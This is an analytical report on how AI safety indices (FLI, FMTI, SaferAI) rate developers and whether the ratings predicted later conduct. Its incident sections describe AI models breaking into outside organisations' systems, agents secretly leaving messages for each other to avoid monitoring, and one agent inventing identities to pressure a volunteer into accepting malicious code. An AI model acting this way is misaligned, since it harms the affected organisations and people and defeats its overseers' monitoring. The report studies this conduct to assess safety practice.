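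Companies with an F can also differ, because the grade covers a range of averages. Meta and Mistral both received an F, although Meta has added loss of control to its framework and published nine pieces of relevant research, and Mistral has done neither. Meta's average may well be higher, but readers can't check because FLI published only letter grades for the domains in July 2026.

Because its grades are close together, the domain also separates companies less than its one-sixth weight suggests, and its main effect is to lower every company's total. In July 2026, its grades spanned only 1.3 points, from D+ to F, while those in the other domains spanned between 2.3 and 3.0.

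### Whether the domain belongs in a safety rating

Critics can object that FLI is grading companies on a speculative danger. Nobody has built a superhuman AI system, so nobody can test whether a plan to control one would work. A rater could instead grade companies only on harms that have already happened, or on tests that other people can repeat.

The best reply is that most of these companies say they are trying to build such systems. FLI reports that many of them expect to succeed within two to five years, and it would be strange to wait until they do before asking about precautions. Axios quotes a similar complaint from Max Tegmark that the companies acknowledge great risks from superintelligence but continue to race towards it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he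 would support a pause, though all three made this conditional on competitors doing the same.

OpenAI's answers to FLI's survey also make the danger sound less remote. The company wrote that a model could plausibly copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research if it was inclined to, had strong hacking skills, and could work on its own for long periods. The claim is about models OpenAI expects to use internally, and OpenAI has a commercial reason not to exaggerate the danger of its products.

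Some companies have also begun to discuss what should happen if control succeeds. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi praises a recent OpenAI post on the subject but argues that promising not to hand the future over to AI is not itself a plan. FLI's reviewers finished before this discussion, so a later edition might judge OpenAI a little differently on this part of its strategy.

The reply is much weaker for a company that doesn't claim to be building superhuman AI. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave companies a choice between publishing a credible plan for controlling such systems and making clear that they don't intend to build them. This is fair, but the grading scale doesn't account for a company that chooses the second option. It would make more sense to exempt that company from the domain than to fail it.

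Another objection is that the panel shares FLI's view of the risk. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Stuart Russell directs a centre devoted to keeping AI compatible with human interests. None of the seven reviewers' biographies describes a sceptic about existential risk. But the panel is not uniform. Tegan Maharaj leads a laboratory that studies ecological risk, and at least one reviewer thought AI-related suicides and cyberattacks deserved more attention than companies give them. Stein-Perlman's scorecard is not an independent check on this point, because he also designed it around preventing catastrophes.

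A more sceptical panel would probably have given different grades on the same evidence. FLI's finding that no company has published a quantitative plan for keeping control doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. Sceptics who accept the finding but think it matters little can dispute whether the domain deserves a sixth of the total, and can compare the companies on the other five domains instead.

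FLI acknowledges the last objection, that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this kind of preparation. Even in China, where the government's AI safety framework calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, FLI found no binding rule or technical standard on the subject. A company could therefore get an F while obeying every applicable law.

The existential safety domain belongs in the index, even though an F in it shouldn't be read as evidence of illegal conduct. Governments often regulate a danger only after it has hurt people, and with an existential risk they might not get a second chance. FLI says it wants its index to cover serious risks that existing rules leave out. Regulators couldn't learn what they had missed from a rating that only repeated those rules.

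## Whether rankings have predicted later conduct

People who use a safety ranking to choose a supplier or draft a law usually want to know what the companies will do next. A rating's predictive validity is how well it matches a company's later conduct. Nobody appears to have published a study of this for any ranking of AI developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could become substantially safer by copying the best parts of one another's frameworks, but acknowledge that this assumes better frameworks reduce risk.

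Comparing the rankings with events of the past few years provides little evidence that a high rank predicts good conduct, though this is partly because the comparisons are poor.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs a rating made before the conduct. FLI lowered xAI to seventh place only after the Grok image scandal, so that rank can't count as a prediction of the scandal.

The researcher also has to define the outcome in advance, because so much happened in 2026 that anyone could pick events to make a given company look careful or reckless.

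Misconduct must be equally likely to come to light at every company, or the test will mostly measure how closely each one was watched. The test also needs enough companies. With four, only a perfect match between the rankings by rating and by outcome would have less than a 5% chance of arising at random. With nine, a rank correlation of 0.6 would meet that threshold.

None of the available comparisons meets all these conditions.

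| Outcome | Earlier rating | Outcome defined first? | Equal chance of observation? | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, to December 2024 | FMTI, October 2023 | Mostly | No, it depends on what companies publish | 5 |
| Weakened pause pledges, by June 2026 | FLI, December 2025 | No | Roughly, because the pledges are public | 4 |
| Break-ins by AI models in 2026 | FLI, December 2025 | No | No | 8 |
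| UK AI Security Institute's runs, July 2026 | FLI, December 2025 | No | Nearly | 2 named |

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, protecting their weights and reporting on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%.

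The FMTI's first edition, from October 2023, came early enough to serve as a prediction. Five of the signatories appear in every edition of the index. In 2023 they ranked in the order Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon. On the commitments, OpenAI came first, followed by Anthropic and Google, with Meta and Amazon tied for last. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.1, and it is the same when the FMTI's May 2024 scores are used.

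The result is surprising because two of the researchers, Bommasani and Klyman, worked on both projects, and the team modelled its method on the FMTI's. Meta accounts for most of the mismatch. Without it, the coefficient for the 2023 scores would be 0.8. Meta earned its high FMTI score by documenting Llama 2, but this did not help it with commitments on subjects such as protecting weights, where Meta scored zero.

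SaferAI's scores match the commitments much better. The table shows the eight companies that Wang and colleagues and SaferAI both scored.

| Company | White House commitments, December 2024 | SaferAI, later study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

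The coefficient here is about 0.86, high for eight companies. But SaferAI's study came after the period that Wang and colleagues examined, so its scores can't have predicted conduct during that period. If anything, the record on the commitments predicted SaferAI's scores. Both may reflect the companies' resources. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places on the commitments with an average of 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

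The commitments are also a weak measure of conduct, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and most of the commitments did not require publication. The researchers also credited constructive steps even when a company was doing something that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

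Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 probably protect their weights well but say nothing about it. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above 66.7%, and with 11 zeros the average could be at most 20.8%.

xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not among the signatories, so the study can't show whether the companies near the bottom of FLI's index break more promises than those at the top.

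### Pledges to pause

The top-ranked companies did back away from an important promise. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. For some, whether they pause now depends on what their competitors do. Anthropic changed its pledge in the framework it adopted in February 2026, two months after FLI again ranked it first.

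A high rank did not prevent companies from weakening their pledges. But a company can only weaken a pledge it has made, and four of the nine companies in FLI's index have no published framework, while a fifth, xAI, has thresholds with no stated consequences. The four that weakened their pledges were therefore probably the only ones with much to weaken. If so, all the companies that could have weakened their pledges did, and no ranking could have predicted which of them would.

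The episode counts more against giving credit for firm wording. SaferAI rewards such wording, and METR found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. A company can receive this credit and later rewrite the document. After nine months, Anthropic replaced the framework that had earned it 34% from SaferAI. Raters could give less credit for commitments that a company can withdraw without notice or penalty.

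### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The table draws on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

| Company | FLI rank, Dec 2025 and July 2026 | Whose systems | When | How it became public |
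|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st, 1st | Three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| OpenAI | 2nd, 2nd | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July | Hugging Face reported an attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role days later |
| OpenAI | 2nd, 2nd | An Australian government portal for health statistics | 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it on 24 September |
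| Google DeepMind | 3rd, 3rd | Three companies | May | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| Meta | 6th, 4th | One company | Not stated | Meta announced it by 5 August |

FLI stopped collecting evidence for the July edition on 3 June. Google's break-ins and at least one of Anthropic's had already happened by then, but neither company had disclosed them, so the reviewers graded both companies without knowing about them. The December 2025 edition is better to treat as a prediction because it came before all the events in the table.

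The cases are not equally serious. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, of the cases public by early August, only the attack on Hugging Face involved models breaking out of a closed test environment. Anthropic's models had internet access because Irregular, an outside firm testing them, had left it open by mistake. OpenAI disclosed a similar case. In all of these cases, the models still did things their developers had not intended.

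The four companies with confirmed break-ins hold the top four places in FLI's July 2026 index, and no other company in the index appears in the Associated Press timeline. Four companies chosen at random from nine would fill those places only one time in 126. Read naively, this suggests that a high rank in FLI's index predicts misconduct almost perfectly.

### Why the counts mislead

A better explanation is that what puts a company near the top of a practice ranking also makes its incidents more likely to happen in a test and to become public.

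Capability is part of the explanation, because a model that can't hack can't break into another company's servers, however badly its developer supervises it. OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, which outside testers particularly want to examine. Two testers reported further cases on 4 August, again involving models from these two companies, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

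A developer's record of incidents also depends on how much outside testing it arranges. Irregular ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models broke into other systems. FLI gives companies credit for outside testing before release, so the practice that raised their grades also exposed them to Irregular's mistakes, a risk that developers who never hired an outside tester did not face. Irregular said that Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, so the cases are not independent.

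A company also has to look for incidents to find them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found its three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. If another developer's models misbehaved at the same rate but the company reviewed only 1,000 runs, it would have about a 2% chance of finding any incidents.

The total also depends on what people count. The Associated Press timeline has about a dozen entries. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, claims that the company alone has had at least 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested that claim. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures can all be accurate if one includes only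 break-ins that made the news and another includes every suspicious event in a log.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, describes the same difficulty with its own index of AI incidents. The index combines actual harms, attempts that companies stopped, and allegations in lawsuits, and the report calls it very noisy. The report still concludes that AI use is growing much faster than incidents. A fair comparison of developers would also have to account for use, by counting incidents per test run or per user, but no developer has published the figures needed to do this.

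An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This is a fair point about the existence of the problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI handled it as well as the other labs did.

None of this shows that the rankings were right. If xAI's or DeepSeek's models have never broken into anything, the low-ranked companies have done better on this outcome, perhaps only because their models are weaker or they run fewer risky tests. If such break-ins have happened and nobody has noticed, the low-ranked companies have done worse. There isn't enough public information to tell which is true. Cohere, a competitor, described the closest thing to such a case at a lower-ranked developer. It said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model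 had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test.

### What outsiders noticed, and who told them

Reports from victims and independent researchers depend less on how open a company is. Hugging Face itself detected the attack against it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits on its sites, according to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical commentary on the incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported that agents, apparently OpenAI's, had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website.

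By this measure OpenAI has the worst record of the four companies. That fits Anthropic's higher rank but not OpenAI's place above Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI may have had more agents running, or ones that were easier to trace, which could partly explain its record.

The companies' disclosures allow a more specific test, because serious incident reporting is one of FLI's indicators for Information Sharing. In July 2026, Anthropic had a B+ in this domain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a B-, and Meta had a D+. Anthropic looked for incidents and published what it found, which is consistent with its grade. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the Australian government, according to AI Central, and Australia's prime minister complained about the delay. Meta published its case within about a week of Anthropic's announcement, while Google didn't confirm its May break-ins until September, after a newspaper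 asked. Meta therefore did better than Google, the reverse of what their grades would suggest. However, Google may have learned of its break-ins much later than May, in which case it was slow to detect them but not to disclose them.

OpenAI's grade for Existential Safety may have benefited from its description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. Yet the Center for AI Safety reports that, from May 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests were leaving each other messages without the company's knowledge. The agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI removed their access and the message board, and continued training. Within days the agents set up another board, and they later attacked Hugging Face.

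OpenAI's description may have been accurate, since it covered coding agents, while the agents here were in hacking tests. But a reviewer could easily have concluded from it that OpenAI watched its agents more closely than it did, because a description of one monitoring system shows little about what a company leaves unmonitored.

FLI's written advice was more useful here than its grades. In its July report, FLI urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using a model widely inside the company. The failure that followed was close to the one FLI had warned about, though not quite the same. The match doesn't deserve too much weight, because FLI gave the nine companies more than two dozen recommendations, and some were likely to look wise later.

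### The UK institute's common test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came much closer to giving each model the same chance of being observed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. After a security alert, it reviewed all the runs and found ten in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

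The ten runs contained 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. AISI used Mythos 5 more often, so these counts are not directly comparable.

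| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five models AISI did not name | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The share of runs in which Mythos 5 acted out of bounds was about seven times Sol's, so the difference in the number of runs explains very little. If the runs were independent, a gap in shares at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

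But the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Nine affected runs may therefore be much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to misbehave. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI doesn't say in its summary how many of the wrongly set up runs each model had.

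The clean record of the other five models is only weak evidence that any one of them has a lower incident rate than Mythos 5. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's rate would have about a 12% chance of completing nine runs without an incident. AISI also didn't say which companies made the five models.

All four practice rankings put Anthropic above OpenAI, but this test puts it below. This is evidence against the rankings, but it covers only one pair of companies, and a random ranking would order any one pair correctly half the time. The test also used only one model from each company, with filters turned off that ordinary users can't remove. Gray Swan's results for cheating also put OpenAI ahead, though other tests of cheating favour Anthropic.

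The test is more informative about Anthropic alone. FLI had praised the company's tests of whether its models scheme, and Anthropic tells Claude in a published document almost never to deceive anyone. In October, Anthropic disclosed that in its own review of the episode, it had found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began," even when it told the model that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic says that its newer models are less likely to act this way. A company whose practices every rater considers the best in the industry can therefore still produce a model that behaves like this.

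### Pauses, a delayed model and outside investigators

How a company responds to incidents may reveal more about its priorities than the incidents themselves. OpenAI's response was costly. In August it said it was pausing internal uses of its Astra model that did not meet stricter security standards. In September it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about the model's unauthorised behaviour. AI Central reports that OpenAI also paused training of its frontier models and moved 5–10% of its computing power to safety monitoring, though it kept selling all its existing products.

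FLI criticised OpenAI and three other companies for weakening their pledges to pause, yet within months OpenAI had paused some of its work without waiting for competitors. In this respect, its conduct was better than its written commitments. A rater who read only the documents would have missed this, just as one who read only the descriptions of monitoring would have missed the message boards. But OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company, and the pledges were meant to make companies stop before something like that happened.

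OpenAI also let two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spend six days at its offices studying the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack. This investigation went well beyond what FLI can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

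In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme for four outside groups: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The business site Inc. Russia reports that the groups will get access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo, which will look for signs that models sabotage their developers' work, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. An investigator limited to an agreed scope could miss the kind of activity that OpenAI itself missed from May to July.

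Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that by September Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". This is the best evidence that the order of the practice rankings has some predictive value for later conduct, because the top two companies made the most demanding offer. Those companies were also under the most public pressure, so the offer may have resulted as much from the incidents as from the practices that FLI had rewarded.

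The accord does not help to test the rankings, because xAI and Anthropic signed the same text although FLI had given xAI an F and Anthropic a C+. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed it on 29 September. It asks companies to monitor their models, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, hire an outside assessor and have a board committee receive the reports. Any difference between xAI and Anthropic will appear in whether xAI appoints an assessor.

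### How to run a proper test

A researcher could start a fair test now by taking FLI's July 2026 order as the fixed rating and announcing what they will measure before collecting any data. One possible measure, based on AISI's exercise, is the share of runs in which a company's newest model acts outside its limits. To distinguish reliably between a model that oversteps in 20% of runs and one that does so in 10%, the researcher would need about 200 runs of each, many more than in AISI's exercise. Testing all nine of FLI's companies would take 1,800. Each run would also have to be isolated from the others so that one agent could not leave instructions for the next.

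Differences in capability would remain a problem, since a weak model may cause no trouble only because it lacks the ability. Testing models when they reach the same level of hacking skill would be fairer than testing them on the same date. The Center for AI Safety cites AISI's estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai could therefore have comparable models in 2027, if the gap doesn't widen.

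Such a test would still measure models rather than the companies that FLI grades. A second outcome could be how long a company takes to warn the victim after it discovers a break-in, which depends on people's decisions and not on the model's capability. Companies would have to publish the date they discovered each incident. Anthropic did this for one minor case, a false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police. It found the tip on 28 September and told the police nine days later.

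## Whether evidence, criteria or values explain the disagreements

We can't yet tell from developers' later conduct which rater is right, but we can work out roughly why the raters differ. Most of their disagreements seem to come from what they count and how they score it, and fewer from how they weight it. Missing evidence seems to make the raters agree more than they otherwise would.

### How researchers split disagreement into three parts

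The terms scope, measurement and weight come from *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022), which compared six agencies' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The paper puts the correlation between credit ratings at 0.99, while the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative's *The Aggregate Confusion Project* gives 0.92. Credit agencies all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, but ESG agencies, like raters of AI safety, first have to decide what good performance means.

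Berg and colleagues attribute 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight. To calculate this, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated how much weight each agency gives each category. For any company and any two agencies, the difference between the ratings has three parts:

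- Scope is the part that comes from categories only one of the agencies covers.
- Measurement is the difference between their scores in shared categories, using one common set of weights for both.
- Weight is whatever remains.

An invented company shows how this works.

| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight | Common weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 60 | 50% | 80 | 50% | 50% |
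| Governance | 40 | 30% | 30 | 50% | 40% |
| Water use | 90 | 20% | – | – | – |

Rater A gives the company 60 overall and rater B gives it 55. Differences in scope raise A's score relative to B's by 0.2 × 90 = 18 points. Differences in measurement contribute 0.5 × (60 − 80) + 0.4 × (40 − 30) = −6, and differences in weight contribute the remaining −7. The gap is only 5 points because these larger differences mostly cancel out.

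Across many companies, each source's share is the covariance between its part and the total difference, divided by the variance of the total difference. The shares add up to 100%, and a share is negative if that part tends to offset the others.

The split between scope, measurement and weight depends on how finely the researchers define the categories. If they had treated only identical indicators as comparable, the agencies would have had nothing in common and all the disagreement would have counted as differences in scope. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

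### A rough version for AI developers

Nobody can repeat this calculation for the AI rankings, because only five companies appear in all four and FLI doesn't publish scores for individual indicators. Even if it did, many different sets of weights for the 37 indicators could produce the same nine overall scores. But we can make two raters more alike in one respect and check whether their rankings become more alike too.

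Comparing FLI with SaferAI is the cleanest test of whether differences in scope explain the disagreements, because FLI's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators. For the five companies both cover, FLI's July 2026 grades in that domain have a rank correlation of 0.9 with SaferAI's later study. FLI's overall order has the same correlation with that study, so matching the scope doesn't improve the agreement. In both comparisons, the only difference is the order of Google DeepMind and Meta.

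SaferAI's researchers attribute that difference to scope. Scope can't fully explain it in FLI's case, because FLI's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's framework to Meta's in both of the last two editions, even when grading only frameworks. Measurement is therefore a more likely source, though revisions to the documents may also have contributed.

One possible cause is what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect, in which an agency that thinks well of a company in one category tends to score it higher in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. A reviewer who admires Google DeepMind's research might read its loosely worded framework more generously than a reviewer who doesn't.

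FLI and the FMTI allow a similar test. FLI's Information Sharing grades and the FMTI both assess openness, yet those grades correlate slightly less with the FMTI (about 0.75) than FLI's overall scores do (about 0.79). The Information Sharing domain covers subjects such as lobbying and voluntary agreements, while the FMTI covers subjects such as training data. This difference counts as measurement if openness is a single category, and as scope if each subject is its own category.

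Some rankings plainly differ in scope. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index in December that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. Its name is almost the same as that of FLI's AI Safety Index, but a company could do well on Artificial Analysis' index without having a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

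### What a missing answer costs

The five companies that answered FLI's 2026 survey hold the top five places, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) hold the bottom four. Not answering may have lowered their scores, but a company with little to report also has little reason to answer.

Not answering the survey directly lowers a company's overall score by at most 0.07 points if the Information Sharing indicators count equally. The indirect effect can be larger, particularly in Governance and Accountability, which is mostly about whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta and Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy, but it still had some evidence to assess from their survey answers or related documents.

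If xAI had answered the survey and described a policy good enough to raise its Governance grade from an F to Meta's D+, its overall score would have risen by 0.10 to 0.22 points, depending on where in the F range it started. The credit for answering would have brought the gain to between 0.17 and 0.29. xAI was 0.23 points behind Z.ai, so it might have come fifth instead of seventh. But Z.ai answered the survey and still failed Governance, so answering improves that grade only if the company has something good to report.

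The FMTI depends on companies' cooperation too. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of contacted companies prepared their own reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. The FMTI team wrote the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral.

The 29-point gap between companies that prepared reports and those that didn't overstates how much a missing report lowers a company's score. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, account for much of the gap. The other four companies with reports averaged 36.5 points, only 11.5 more than the companies without them. Even 11.5 points is probably too high an estimate, because companies that prepare reports may also be more open in general.

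If we nevertheless add 11.5 points to every company without a report, DeepSeek passes Google and Alibaba passes OpenAI. The FMTI's correlation with FLI then drops from 0.79 to 0.48, or to 0.64 with half that adjustment. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not cooperate with either rater, so part of the apparent agreement about their safety practices may reflect which companies cooperate.

Berg and colleagues set missing category scores to zero, and they acknowledge that this assumes missing data indicate poor performance. AI raters often make the same assumption. It is reasonable if the aim is to encourage disclosure, but less so if the aim is to estimate how carefully a company works.

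### FLI's order without Current Harms

Current Harms is FLI's only domain that focuses on outcomes, so removing it shows how much FLI's order depends on that choice of criteria. Since the overall score is the average of six domains, a company's score without Current Harms is

(6 × overall score − Current Harms score) / 5.

The Future of Life Institute gives only letter grades for the domains, so the table shows a range for each company. A C, for example, appears to cover averages from 2.0 up to 2.3. The ranges are about 0.06 wide for most companies and 0.14 wide for those with an F. Rounding in the overall scores could move each end by 0.006.

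| Company | Overall score | Current Harms | Score without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 2.59–2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95–2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | 1.38–1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | C- | 0.66–0.72 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | C- | 0.64–0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.26–0.40 |

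The top four keep their order. xAI scores about the same as Z.ai and Alibaba and could finish anywhere from fifth to seventh. All three would be close to the 0.7 cutoff between a D- and an F, so which of them failed would depend on differences too small to see in the published grades. DeepSeek and Mistral might also switch ranks.

Removing the domain doesn't bring FLI's ranking closer to the FMTI's, even though the FMTI has no tests of model behaviour. The correlation between the two rankings stays at 0.79 or drops to as little as 0.67, depending on where xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral fall within their ranges. FLI's attention to outcomes therefore explains why xAI ranks below the two Chinese companies, but not why FLI and the FMTI disagree.

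### Weights and the reviewers' discretion

Changing the weights of FLI's domains would barely change the top of its ranking, because each of the top three companies has a letter grade at least as high as the next company's in every domain. A rater could put OpenAI first by giving Risk Assessment almost all the weight, but few people would want such a rating.

Weights matter more below the leaders, though the change would still have to be large. Alibaba would overtake Meta only if Current Harms counted for somewhere between 38% and 49% of the total, instead of 17%. A modest change in weights can reverse only pairs that were nearly tied, such as Google DeepMind and Meta in SaferAI's study. This is consistent with the ESG study, in which weights explained a small share of the disagreement.

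The weights within each domain are harder to examine because each reviewer chooses their own. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across the panel. Some reviewers' comments suggest that their values differ. One thought companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and had lost touch with real risks, including deaths. Another criticised xAI for publishing no tests of whether Grok can do AI research. These two reviewers might weight the same indicators differently.

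Reviewers also have to decide how much Chinese regulation should count in a company's favour. FLI gives them a summary of the relevant laws and standards but doesn't tell them how to use it. FLI says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. A reviewer who puts more trust in draft laws and standards could reasonably give Alibaba and Z.ai better grades on the same evidence.

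Outsiders can't measure how far the reviewers agree because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. Three D+ grades average 1.3, and one A and two Fs average 1.33. Readers would see a D+ in both cases, even though the grades in the second differed sharply.

An appendix to *When Experts Disagree* (2018) distinguishes reliability from agreement. Raters are reliable if their scores rise and fall together, and they agree if their scores are interchangeable. If one reviewer always grades one letter lower than another, the two are perfectly reliable but never agree. Reliability matters more for a ranking, because a uniformly harsh reviewer lowers every company alike, while agreement matters more for FLI's claim that the whole industry falls short.

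FLI could publish a measure of agreement without revealing who gave which grade. Berg and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters, and got 0.55 for the six ESG agencies. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. If FLI's panel scored well above that, readers would have good reason to trust its grades more than any single rater's.

The raters could also all adopt the same criteria. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. AI developers could similarly write their frameworks to fit a standard list. It is harder to satisfy several different ratings at once through wording alone.

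### The military-use indicator

The military-use indicator that FLI added in 2026 is an example of how evidence, criteria and values can be mixed in one judgement. It covers both how far a company supplies AI for military purposes and the policies, transparency and safeguards that govern this work. A company can therefore lose marks for doing military work at all, or for doing it carelessly.

Six of the nine companies in the index now seek defence partnerships, but the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. They also credited Anthropic for its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February the company had refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

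The evidence about the strike is poor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system, and that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) interviewed Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for FLI's index. Nong objected that Anthropic limits certain uses of its models rather than outcomes, so even a fatal mistake by Claude might not cross a red line.

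This is partly a dispute about criteria. Anthropic did fairly well if a good safeguard is one where the company forbids the most dangerous uses and keeps to its rules, but the rules may have failed if a good safeguard must prevent civilian deaths. The dispute is also about values, and better evidence about Minab would not settle that part, because some people think an AI company should help defend its country and others think it should have no part in choosing targets.

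With equal weights, the indicator could change a company's overall score by at most 0.08, far less than Anthropic's lead of 0.38. A reviewer might give it much more weight. In the extreme case, if the panel had given Anthropic zero for the whole Current Harms domain, its overall score would have been between 2.16 and 2.21, behind OpenAI's 2.28. But OpenAI has also dropped its ban on military work. If both companies got zero for the domain, OpenAI would score between 1.90 and 1.95, and Anthropic would be first again.

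Anthropic would therefore keep first place under a strict rule against military work if the reviewers applied it to every company. It could lose first place only if they penalised Anthropic alone. That could be fair if Anthropic's work did more harm, but they might also have singled the company out because journalists had reported more about it. The published comments don't show whether they singled it out, since the reviewers may have considered other companies' military work without mentioning it. Either way, Anthropic's Current Harms grade rose from a C+ to a B- in the edition that introduced the indicator.

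### The likeliest source for each company

The table below gives one main disagreement for each company. For Alibaba and Z.ai, it is between two of FLI's own domains, and for Mistral it is between FLI and the company. High confidence means the stated source is enough to produce the disagreement by itself. Medium means the source fits the evidence but something else probably contributes, and low means another source could easily be the main one.

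Weight isn't the likeliest source in any row, though values may still lie behind some of the differences in scope.

| Company | Main disagreement | Likeliest source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ahead of OpenAI in all four practice rankings, but behind it in some tests of model behaviour | Scope: company practices or model behaviour | Medium |
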